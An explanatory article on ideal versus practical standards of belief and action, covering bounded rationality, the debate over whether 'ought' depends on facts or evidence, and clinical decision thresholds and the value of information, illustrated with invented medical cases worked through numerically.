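# Ideal and practical standards of belief and action: deciding well with limited time and information

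## What is the difference between an ideal and a practical standard?

An ideal standard of belief or action describes what a person should believe or do if some or all of the usual limits on information and thinking did not apply. A practical standard describes what is reasonable for someone with the information, time and abilities they actually have. Philosophers, economists and psychologists use both kinds to judge decisions, and "bounded rationality" is their name for the study of what is rational for agents with limited information, time and computing power. The same choice can be reasonable by a practical standard and mistaken by an ideal one, as when a chess player with a minute left on the clock picks a sensible move but overlooks a winning one.

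Theorists can remove different limits and still call a standard "ideal". The two limits that matter most are missing information, meaning facts a person has not learned, and limited thinking, meaning the inability to work out, in the time available or at all, what the known facts imply. Some writers use "ideal" more broadly. McKenna and Dunne, in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, also count a theory of knowledge as ideal if it ignores oppressive institutions or widespread misconceptions. The literature on decisions mostly uses the narrower sense, which concerns what one person knows and can compute.

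### A doctor, a drug and an uncertain infection

The disease, drug and numbers in this case are invented. A doctor thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a patient has a dangerous infection. A drug is available, but it has harmful side effects. The scores below measure how well things turn out for the patient, and higher is better.

| | Patient is infected | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug given now | 90 | 90 |
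| No drug | 60 | 100 |
| Drug given after a delay | 90, minus 5 for each hour | 90 |

A doctor who knew whether the patient was infected would give an infected patient the drug at once, scoring 90 instead of 60, and withhold it from a healthy one, scoring 100 instead of 90. The real doctor does not know, and finding out takes time, which lowers the score if the patient is infected.

Her problem is a lack of information. If her evidence supports a probability of 0.4, a perfect reasoner with the same chart would also arrive at 0.4 and would not know whether the patient is infected either.

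### Credence, coherence, updating and expected utility

The doctor's 0.4 is a credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, states those laws informally. No credence is below 0, a necessary truth gets credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. The doctor, who has credence 0.4 that the patient is infected, must therefore have credence 0.6 that the patient is not. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the everyday example that nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

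Updating is changing one's credences in response to new evidence. The standard rule, conditionalization, sets the new credence in a hypothesis equal to the old credence that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the old credence in the evidence. Someone who draws a card from a shuffled pack has credence 1/4 that it is a heart (and therefore red) and 1/2 that it is red. When she learns that it is red, her credence that it is a heart should become 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2.

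An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example in which the aim is to have more money. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5 on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average falls to zero, so the first gamble is better. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The person must be able to rank any two gambles without going in circles. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

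Following all of these rules takes a great deal of thinking, but a person can do it while knowing very little about the world.

### How the two limits come apart

Logical truths are necessary, so a coherent person has credence 1 in every one of them, including theorems that no one has yet proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It would be an extraordinary achievement, but the doctor could have it and still not know whether her patient is infected.

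Philosophers dispute whether a standard can reasonably demand logical omniscience without also demanding factual omniscience. Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if perfect logical knowledge is an ideal because we can approach it more or less closely, then perfect factual knowledge is an ideal for the same reason. Yet no one calls a person irrational merely for not knowing a fact. Smithies replies by imagining a demon that fills someone's senses with illusions. The victim has many false beliefs about the world but may still be reasoning perfectly well. If the demon then makes contradictions seem true to her, so that she accepts them, it seems wrong to say that she is as rational as ever and merely mistaken.

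Smithies grants that one can resist this contrast, and other philosophers have. Michael Huemer holds that the victim who is wrong about logic can be fully rational, while Timothy Williamson denies that the victim of illusions can be. The example makes a good case for treating the two kinds of ignorance differently when judging whether someone has reasoned badly. But it gives no reason to stop asking what an all-knowing person would do, since a doctor, for example, wants to know what is actually wrong with her patient.

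Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, gives another reason why the ideal of rational belief does not require knowing everything. Suppose it rained in Lima this morning, but you are uncertain whether it did. A rule that you ought to believe every actual truth would require you to believe both that it rained and that you are uncertain whether it did. But once you are certain that it rained, the second belief is false, so following the rule leads you to break it. Carr's argument concerns rules for belief and does not affect the question of which treatment would turn out best if the patient is in fact infected.

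Elga and Rayo build their paper on the opposite case, in which someone has everything needed for the answer but cannot work it out. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson correctly answers a logic problem by noon. Experienced logicians need hours for the problem, Watson has never thought about it, and noon is seconds away. Then Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. The question is whether he may look at it, which would take a tiny bit of effort.

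Of course Watson may read the note, but the standard theory, as decision theorists usually apply it, wrongly implies that he should leave it alone. The solution to a logic problem is a logical truth, so a coherent Watson already has credence 1 in it. Reading the note would take a little effort and add nothing to what he believes, so leaving it alone has the higher expected utility. The theory goes wrong because Watson lacks only time to think, and it doesn't take that into account.

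Watson might manage with a free afternoon, but there are other tasks that no one could finish, however fast they worked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who wants to check that her beliefs do not contradict one another. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, the number of combinations to check has 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

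Elga and Rayo show that we can't get a practical standard of coherence just by removing the hard parts of the ideal one. If we drop the requirement of coherence altogether, nothing prevents Watson from being more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny", which is a plain mistake even for someone in a hurry. Suppose we instead require him to respect only the obvious logical connections, which means being at least as confident of a conclusion as of the claim it obviously follows from. In a long proof where each line obviously follows from the one before, his credence in the second line must be at least as high as in the first, his credence in the third at least as high as in the second, and so on. His credence in the last line must therefore be at least as high as in the first, even if the last line is a theorem that nobody would call obvious, so the requirement covers hard logical connections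 as well as easy ones.

Elga and Rayo propose describing a person by several sets of credences instead of one. Each set is coherent in itself and tied to a kind of situation, and they judge a choice by the set that is available when the person makes it. Suppose two people doing a crossword need a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other can use that information when writing an essay but not when filling in the blanks. Elga and Rayo do not claim that their proposal is the only solution. But any usable standard for limited people needs some account of how their thinking works, and the ideal theory does not supply it.

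### Simon's proposal

The modern discussion began in economics. Economists had long reasoned about "economic man", an imaginary person who knows all or nearly all the relevant facts about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option best satisfies them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing him with agents who choose rationally within the limits of the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Much of the model was already in Simon's 1953 draft, which he wrote as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

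Under the classical picture, a person must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for consequences he did not anticipate. He must also rank all the outcomes consistently, and either know what each option will lead to or have definite probabilities for it. Simon saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do these calculations, or could. He argued that a theory should treat limits on computing capacity as part of the problem an organism has to solve, because they are just as real as an animal's top speed, which everyone would include in a description of its options.

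Simon's main illustration was chess, which works well because the players can see the whole board. Every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but a player can recognize only some of them as clearly won. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight on each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position instead of the best line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two middle-game positions he tried. Taking the first option that meets a preset level of acceptability later became known as satisficing.

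Two chessboard experiments by one man are weak evidence, and Simon admitted that he was relying on "casual empiricism". But the conceptual point does not depend on them. Simon distinguished the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from the question of how to enlarge its abilities so that it does better when judged "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He did not want to give up the more complete model, because he thought we usually need a broader criterion that covers two ways of deciding before we can say that one is more rational than the other.

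Philosophers still disagree about how ideal and practical standards fit together. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, David Thorstad describes theories of bounded rationality as accounts of how people should think given some of their mental limits, and theories of ideal rationality as accounts of how they should think without those limits. He cites Ralph Wedgwood's image of an angel inside the thinker's head that knows all her mental states and does every calculation she needs. The angel has no special knowledge of the outside world, so it is ideal only with respect to the thinker's own mind. Thorstad sets out two readings. On the weaker one, the angel's verdict and the bounded one are both legitimate answers to different questions. On the stronger one, which he leans toward, there is only one kind of rationality, and it takes our limits into account, just as nobody posits a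 special kind of rational action for people who could lift five-ton boulders. Carr defends the ideal theory, and *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) is a reply to her.

### Describing, setting a standard and giving advice

Much confusion in this area comes from mixing up descriptive, normative and prescriptive work, which *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) distinguishes. A descriptive theory describes how people actually decide, and is judged by whether it matches their observed choices. A normative theory describes how ideally rational people would decide, and is judged by whether it is an acceptable picture of rational choice. Prescriptive work gives advice to real people, and is judged by whether they make better decisions with it.

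Their medical example illustrates all three. Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. Some subjects saw these figures as numbers of survivors and others as numbers of deaths. Treatment B was the choice of 61% of those who saw deaths and 37% of those who saw survivors.

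That is a descriptive finding. The two groups had the same information, so by the usual normative standard the wording should have made no difference. The finding is not an objection to the standard, just as children's mistakes in addition are not an objection to arithmetic. But it does create a problem for an adviser, who has to present the figures in some form. The researchers tried the obvious remedy of giving both versions together, but the answers were much closer to those of the group that had read about deaths, perhaps because deaths are more striking. When the researchers pointed out inconsistencies in people's own answers, most were inclined to change an answer but were unsure which one.

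Good advice therefore depends on facts about the person receiving it, which the ideal standard leaves out. Bell and his colleagues say that the best advice for some people is to carry on as they are, because a new method of analysis might get in the way of their thinking, while others should split the problem into parts and ask experts about some of them. A practical standard, unlike advice, is a way of judging whether the doctor acted reasonably with what she had, and she can meet it without having been advised. Advice has to be usable, and for a doctor with an infected patient losing 5 points an hour, that may mean a rule she can apply in a minute, even if it took someone else a month to work out.

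## Does what you ought to do depend on the facts or on what you know?

Suppose the doctor with the possibly infected patient gives the drug, and the patient turns out to have been healthy. He scores 90 when he could have scored 100, so withholding the drug would have been better. But it doesn't obviously follow that she ought to have withheld it. Philosophers disagree about whether what she ought to have done depends on the facts, her evidence or her own beliefs.

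### Facts, evidence and beliefs

According to objectivism, you ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, including facts that nobody knows. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this view. On the evidence-relative view, you ought to do what is best given the evidence you have. On the belief-relative view, you ought to do what is best given your actual beliefs, however badly you formed them.

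Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes a doctor who has carefully studied the evidence, which indicates that treatment A cures and treatment B kills, when in fact the reverse is true. Objectivists hold that she ought to give B, while their opponents hold that she ought to give A. If her files also contain a laboratory report showing that A kills, and she has read it but refuses to believe it, the belief-relative view still implies that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter rejects that view because it would let people escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth.

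W. D. Ross, a leading moral philosopher of the 1930s, changed his mind about this question, as Zimmerman (2007) recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. Suppose I promise to return your book by Friday. Ross first thought that I do my duty if and only if you get it by then, however carelessly I pack it. Nine years later, after reading an essay by H. A. Prichard, he thought that my duty is only to try. Zimmerman rejects both answers and holds that I must do whatever is most likely to get the book to you by Friday. A carelessly packed parcel that happens to arrive is therefore not enough, and neither is a sincere but foolish attempt.

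### Two cases where the sensible act is not the best one

The best-known argument against objectivism is in Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In Jackson's version drug A is only very likely to help, but treating it as certain simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose relief scores 90, a complete cure 100 and death −10,000.

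| | B cures, C kills | C cures, B kills | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Give drug B | 100 | −10,000 | −4,950 |
| Give drug C | −10,000 | 100 | −4,950 |

Jill should obviously give drug A. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug for this patient, because in each column some other drug scores 100. With these scores, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that B was the cure for B to be the better choice.

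The miners case has the same structure. Derek Parfit set it out in *What We Together Do* (1988), crediting the idea to Donald Regan, and Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) made a slightly different version famous. Floodwater is about to reach ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and blocking it sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

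| Lives saved | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, although they can be certain that blocking one of them would save another life.

These cases defeat a defence Moore offered in 1912. He allowed that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something, even when the claim is false, as long as it is probably true. That covers the doctor whose evidence misled her about A and B, but not Jill or the rescuers, who know that the sensible act is not in fact the best one.

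Kolodny and MacFarlane add that the defence fails even when the agent can tell which act is probably best. A driver nearing a blind intersection on a country road can be nearly sure that no car is coming, and if none is, speeding through is the best thing to do given all the facts. She should slow down anyway. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, she might reasonably keep going, although the chances and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. They credit Allan Gibbard with the explanation, which is that the facts give only a ranking of the options, whereas a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

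In the infection case, too, withholding the drug is probably the best act, since the probability that the patient is healthy is 0.6. But its expected utility is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84, while giving the drug has a utility of 90 whether or not the patient is infected.

### Advice, inquiry and hindsight

Objectivists also have good evidence, most of which comes from the way people ask for advice when they are unsure. Suppose Jill is about to give drug A when she meets a colleague who knows that C is the cure. It would be natural for him to tell her that she ought to give C, and for her to reply that he is right and she was wrong. If "ought" were about Jill's own evidence, she would have been right all along and he would be mistaken. Thomson remarked that when people ask her for moral advice, she does not just study what they believe, but thinks it "incumbent on me to find out what is the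 case".

People also look for evidence to find out what they ought to do. Jill, for example, might spend the night before treatment reading medical journals. An objectivist can easily explain why, since the reading may bring her closer to an answer that already exists. But if the answer depends on whatever evidence she ends up with, the reading changes the answer instead of uncovering it. Kiesewetter, who himself rejects objectivism, points out that she could then settle the question just as well by doing nothing or by destroying some of her evidence.

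The weakest of the three points is about hindsight. A rescuer who learns afterwards that the miners were in shaft A may well say, "We should have blocked A." But the remark may only express a wish that things had gone better, and few people would conclude that the rescuers decided badly. Kiesewetter thinks it would be odd if what someone ought to have done could depend on information she might have gained only years later.

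Objectivists can account for the rescuers' good judgment by separating wrongdoing from blame. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham gives the example of leaving a cloakroom with someone else's jacket, which looks exactly like your own. You have violated the owner's right to the jacket, but nobody should be indignant with you. In another of his cases, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, and the switch sets off a hidden bomb that kills twenty people. Graham's objectivist holds that Chen acts wrongly but is blameless, and even that Chen would have deserved blame for refusing to help.

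### Evidence-based accounts of advice

Prichard and Ross had an answer to the problem of advice. When the colleague tells Jill that she ought to give C, he gives her evidence that C is the cure, and so makes his own statement true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this works only if she believes him. If she has good reason to think he is malicious, his words don't give her knowledge, and on Prichard and Ross's view his advice is false. Yet it would be rational for him to still believe that she ought to give C.

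*What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) examines two solutions that Zimmerman has proposed. In 2008 Zimmerman held that the colleague can be justified in giving the advice even though it is not yet true, which makes good advice seem like a justified lie. In 2014 he proposed that someone who asks an adviser "What ought I to do?" wants to know what she would be obliged to do later if both of them did as they should in the meantime. Kiesewetter tests this proposal with a case in which the colleague knows which drug is the cure but only shrugs when Jill asks. If both of them had done as they should, he would have told her, and she would then have been obliged to give B or C. On Zimmerman's reading of her question, Jill can therefore work out that A is the wrong answer. But she still ought to give A, so the proposal fails in the same way as objectivism.

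Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence she will have at noon, not on the evidence she has when somebody says what she ought to do. The colleague can truthfully tell her at eleven that she ought to give C, because by noon his advice will be part of her evidence. If he is out of earshot, she ought to give A. If he is in the room and she has no good reason to distrust him, she ought to give C, since she would believe him if she reasoned properly. If she does have good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A.

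This fits most cases well, but it awkwardly implies that a colleague who knows that C is the cure and has decided to keep quiet can truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts this and says it sounds wrong because people who make such statements normally imply that they are using the best information they could share. He also concedes that an adviser who shares information is not, strictly, helping Jill to answer "What ought I to do?", because she could have answered it correctly without the adviser. The adviser is helping with her concern for the patient. Kiesewetter compares this with belief, where someone who cares about the truth should not believe that a hidden coin landed heads, even if it did.

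Kolodny and MacFarlane hold that "ought" always depends on some body of information, but that its meaning does not fix whose. They therefore reject both objectivism and the view that only the agent's own knowledge counts. They reach this position through a puzzle in which the rescuers accept that if the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, yet they ought to block neither.

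Their solution is to give up modus ponens, the basic rule of logic that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", for "if" sentences of this kind. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" describes what to do on the supposition that the miners are there. If they are in A but the rescuers don't know it, the rescuers are not entitled to conclude that they ought to block A. This preserves everything the rescuers want to say, but giving up such a basic rule is a serious drawback, and philosophers are still working on alternatives. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, takes up the same features of "ought". Kiesewetter objects that such theories permit many true but incompatible statements about what one person ought to do at one time.

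### Graham's defence of the facts

Jill's case seems to show that objectivism is useless, or even harmful, for making decisions. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, so Kiesewetter argues that if she were an objectivist, she would have to intend not to give it, and would take a 50% risk of killing someone to avoid a skin complaint.

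Graham replies that objectivists can combine their theory with a method for choosing under uncertainty. Hedonism, the theory that pleasures and pains determine how well someone's life goes, makes no reference to what a person knows. A selfish person who accepts this theory can still use it to value each possible outcome, weigh the values by their probabilities and choose. A moral person can do the same with an objective moral theory. Critics may object that this adds something to the theory, but Graham answers that applying any theory requires adding at least some deductive reasoning.

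*Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* addresses Jill's intention. A morally conscientious person cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than slight ones, so she may knowingly commit a slight wrong to avoid risking a terrible one.

We can measure how wrong an act is by how far it falls short of the best one available. On the scores above, Drug A is certain to fall short by 10, while Drug B falls short by either nothing or 10,100, an average of 5,050. For the miners, the expected shortfall is 1 life for blocking neither shaft and 5 for blocking either one. The option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected utility, because the score of the best act, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whichever option we are assessing. An objectivist who minimizes expected wrongness, measured this way, will therefore always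 make the same choices as someone who maximizes expected utility.

This answers the charge that objectivists must act recklessly. But it means that Jill gives drug A while believing she ought not to, which Kiesewetter finds irrational. Fox makes the related argument that a theory guides someone correctly only if she can reach the right act by correct reasoning, and that this never happens under objectivism. His argument would refute objectivism only if moral theories have to guide people in that sense, and Graham doubts that anyone has shown that they do.

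### Does "ought" have several senses?

An obvious response is that both sides are right. Parfit called an act objectively right if the agent ought to do it when she knows all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if she ought to do it given what she has reason to believe. He wrote that objective rightness is the ideal but has "little practical importance", because we cannot aim at the truth as distinct from what we have reason to believe is true. In his terms, blocking neither shaft is subjectively right and certain to be objectively wrong, which is not a contradiction.

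Distinguishing two senses of "ought" removes much of the disagreement, since both sides can accept that C is in fact the best drug and that A is the best choice for Jill given what she knows. But the distinction does not explain advice. A colleague who tells Jill that she ought to give C is disagreeing with her, and he could not be if they meant different things by "ought".

Kolodny and MacFarlane also show that two senses are not enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B, so that all ten miners live or all ten die. The adviser also knows that if they block A, exactly one will die, and so tells them they ought to block A. That is the best act neither given all the facts, since some other choice would save all ten, nor given the rescuers' evidence, by which they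 should block neither shaft. The adviser's "ought" would need a third sense, and that of another adviser with different information would need a fourth. Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

Kiesewetter and Graham think that a real question remains after we separate the senses of "ought". Jill can consistently believe that she ought to give C relative to one set of facts and A relative to another, but she cannot rationally intend to do both, so she needs one "ought" to act on. Graham says it is the one a conscientious person has in mind when she wonders what it would be wrong to do. The two give opposite accounts of what settles this "ought", and the answer matters in moral theory. For example, if the agent's own perspective alone settles it, then any theory that condemns every act that doesn't actually produce the best results is false.

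The dispute matters less to someone who has to choose. Graham and Kiesewetter both think that a sensible Jill would give drug A, but they disagree about whether she would be doing something wrong. Until she learns more, the objective ought gives her a reason to ask the colleague, but the evidence-relative ought is the one she can act on.

### Evidence under time pressure

The evidence-relative ought is not yet a practical standard, because it allows for limited information but not for limited time. It does not require Jill to know facts that she has no evidence for, but it may require her to see at once everything that her evidence implies. John Watson, for example, has all the evidence he needs to solve Moriarty's logic problem, but he has only seconds, which is not enough time to work out the answer. Kiesewetter counts facts as available if a person would take them into account if she used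 her rational capacities appropriately. Under time pressure, which facts are available depends a good deal on how much thinking "appropriately" requires.

It is also unclear which evidence counts as Jill's, because her evidence can change over time. Suppose she must treat the patient tomorrow afternoon. Her evidence this evening favours drug A, but it also favours spending the night reading the journals, which would in fact reveal that C is the cure. If only the evidence she will have tomorrow counts, reading the journals is not a way of finding out which drug she ought to give. If all the evidence she could have obtained counts, the standard is too demanding. Suppose instead that the journals contain nothing useful, but a former colleague discovered a few days ago that C is the cure. Jill could have learned this by calling him, but she has no reason to think of doing so, and no sensible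 search would have led her to him.

On Kiesewetter's intermediate view, what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have by then if, from now on, she looked for evidence as she ought to. This explains one "ought" by another, but it isn't circular, because whether she ought to start looking now depends only on the evidence she has now. How much looking she ought to do depends on what she can expect to learn and on how much the delay would harm her patient.

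What Jill ought to do can change as time runs out. This evening it is true that she ought to give drug C tomorrow, because a night of reading would show her that it is the cure. If she goes to bed instead and wakes up with too little time to find the article, from that moment she ought to give drug A. She may deserve blame for wasting the night, but she is not therefore obliged to risk the patient's life in the afternoon.

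## How much is more information worth when waiting has a cost?

Whether a doctor should look for more evidence before treating a patient depends on the value of information and the cost of delay. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. The cost of delay is the expected loss from acting later. For the patient who may be infected, both are measured in points on the same scale, so the doctor can subtract the cost from the value.

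A test result is useful to her only if it could change what she does, so the calculation begins with the probability of infection at which she would switch from withholding the drug to giving it.

### The action threshold

Pauker and Kassirer worked out this probability in a 1975 article on treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the conditions of their model. The patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and its side effects are equally bad for sick and healthy people.

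The doctor's case meets these conditions. Let p be the probability of infection. The benefit of the drug, B, is what it adds for an infected patient, which is 90 − 60 = 30. The harm, H, is what a healthy patient loses by taking it, which is 100 − 90 = 10. The expected gain from treating is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. They are equal when

p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives p = H / (H + B) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25.

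This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has higher expected utility than not acting. The doctor's credence of 0.4 is above it, so giving the drug has a higher expected utility (90) than withholding it (84). Giving the drug is better even though the patient is probably healthy, because leaving an infection untreated loses three times as much utility as treating a healthy person.

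The threshold depends on the patient's values as well as on the medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds to the formula a number for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the illness. In the doctor's case, an untreated infection lowers the score by 40 points and the side effects lower it by 10, so the threshold is again 10/40 = 0.25. If her patient minds the side effects twice as much, the threshold rises to 20/40 = 0.5. He should then go without the drug, since treatment would score 80 and no treatment still scores 84.

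They also warn that the formula does not fit illnesses that doctors define by the outcome they want to prevent. For example, someone who has had a blood clot may take a blood thinner to avoid another. The formula then counts the new clot twice, once as the "disease" whose probability it uses and again as the bad outcome whose severity it uses. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead calculate how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment, by dividing the harm of the treatment by the proportion of clots it prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 4% of patients, it would be worth taking when the risk of a clot was above 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%.

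### What a test result is worth

Suppose the doctor could run a perfect test that gave its result instantly. She would treat the patient if he was infected and not otherwise, so her expected score would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = 96. That is 6 more than she gets by treating him now, so no information about the infection could be worth more than 6 points to her. The whole gain comes from the 0.6 chance of sparing an uninfected patient 10 points' worth of side effects.

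Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one detects 90% of infections and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients, and imagine 100 patients like hers. Of the 40 who are infected, 36 test positive and 4 test negative. Of the 60 who are healthy, 12 test positive and 48 test negative. A positive result therefore raises the probability of infection to 36/48 = 0.75, and a negative result lowers it to 4/52, or about 0.08. These probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.25, so she should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one.

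The 48 patients who test positive get the drug and score 90 each. The 48 healthy patients who test negative score 100, and the 4 infected patients the test misses score 60. The average is (48 × 90 + 48 × 100 + 4 × 60) / 100 = 93.6, so the test is worth 3.6 points if it is free and instant.

A weaker test could be worth nothing. If it detected 60% of infections and cleared 50% of healthy patients, the probability of infection would be about 0.44 after a positive result and 0.35 after a negative one. Both are above 0.25, so she would give the drug whatever the result.

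### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

According to the value of information theorem, choosing after learning something never has lower expected utility than choosing now, provided the learning is free. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with the first published proof, in 1931. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was not published until 1990. David Blackwell extended the result for economists and statisticians in 1951, and philosophers mostly know it from an article that I. J. Good published in 1967.

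Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, quotes her example of a playing card drawn from a full pack and lying face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But its back is marked, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct given the evidence behind it, so it is not obvious why 1/5 is better. She answered that betting with more evidence gives an expected gain at least as large as betting with less.

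The doctor's test illustrates Good's proof. Each entry below is the amount one test result contributes to her expected score if she makes a given choice.

| | Give the drug | Withhold the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 0.48 × 90 = 43.2 | 0.36 × 60 + 0.12 × 100 = 33.6 |
| Negative result | 0.52 × 90 = 46.8 | 0.04 × 60 + 0.48 × 100 = 50.4 |
| Total | 90 | 84 |

If she chooses now, she has to pick one column for both rows, and the better column adds up to 90. If she chooses after the test, she can pick the larger entry in each row, which gives 43.2 + 50.4 = 93.6. The larger entry in a row is at least as big as any other entry in that row, so the sum of the largest entries is at least as big as any column total. This holds for any number of results and options. In symbols, with g(k, j) for the entry in row k and column j:

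Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The two sides are equal only if one option is best whatever the result, as with the weaker test. In Ramsey's version the agent can adjust her action by degrees, as a doctor might adjust a dose, so any relevant evidence has some value.

Pettigrew points out that true evidence can still mislead. Four of the 100 patients are infected but test negative, and each loses 30 points because the doctor believed the test. The 48 healthy patients who test negative gain 10 points each. The gains total 480 and the losses 120, so the net gain is 360, or the same 3.6 points per patient. The theorem covers only what the doctor should expect before testing, and an unlucky patient may well do worse because she tested him.

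Pettigrew also describes gathering evidence as adding an option. Without the test, the doctor can give the drug or withhold it. With the test, she can also plan to give it only if the result is positive, and an extra option cannot make her best option worse. If someone already sold a bet with exactly the same payoffs as this plan, gathering the evidence would add nothing.

### Subtracting the cost of delay

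Now suppose the test takes time, and the doctor can run it only once and cannot start the drug while she waits. Each hour of delay reduces the benefit of treating an infected patient by 5 points. With the perfect test she treats every infected patient, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points an hour. The test is worth 6 points, so it is worth waiting for if the result takes less than 6 / 2 = 3 hours.

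With the imperfect test, only 36 of every 100 patients are infected and get the drug late, because the other 4 infected patients never get it. Each hour of delay therefore lowers the average score by 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 points, and the test breaks even at 3.6 / 1.8 = 2 hours. The alternative is always to treat now, which scores 90 points.

| Wait for the result | Expected score, perfect test | Expected score, imperfect test |
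|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 93.6 |
| 1 hour | 94 | 91.8 |
| 2 hours | 92 | 90 |
| 3 hours | 90 | 88.2 |

If the doctor waits without learning anything, her expected score from the drug falls by 2 points an hour. After three hours it is 84, which is no better than never giving the drug.

How long the doctor should wait also depends on how likely the infection was to begin with. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of infection is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it is between them. Kohn's *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009) derives each threshold by setting the expected costs of two strategies equal.

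The same method works for the running case. Compared with treating no one, an instant test gains 30 points for each infected patient it detects (90% of them) and loses 10 points for each healthy patient it wrongly flags (20% of them). Gains and losses are equal when 27p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/29, or about 0.07. Compared with treating everyone, the test gains 10 points for each healthy patient it clears (80% of them) and loses 30 points for each infected patient it misses (10% of them). Gains and losses are equal when 8(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 8/11, or about 0.73.

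Kohn's formulas include a fixed cost for the test, which suits a fee or a painful procedure. Delay harms only the infected patients who get the drug late, so in the doctor's case the loss is 0.9 × 5 × p points per hour of waiting rather than a fixed amount.

| Wait for the result | Withhold the drug if p is below | Treat without testing if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 hour | 0.08 | 0.52 |
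| 2 hours | 0.10 | 0.40 |

As the wait gets longer, the upper threshold falls much faster than the lower one rises. A doctor who thinks infection is fairly likely should be the least willing to wait, because she would probably give the drug anyway, just later. The two thresholds meet at 0.25 when the result takes 4 hours and 40 minutes, and from then on the test is not worth waiting for, however likely infection is.

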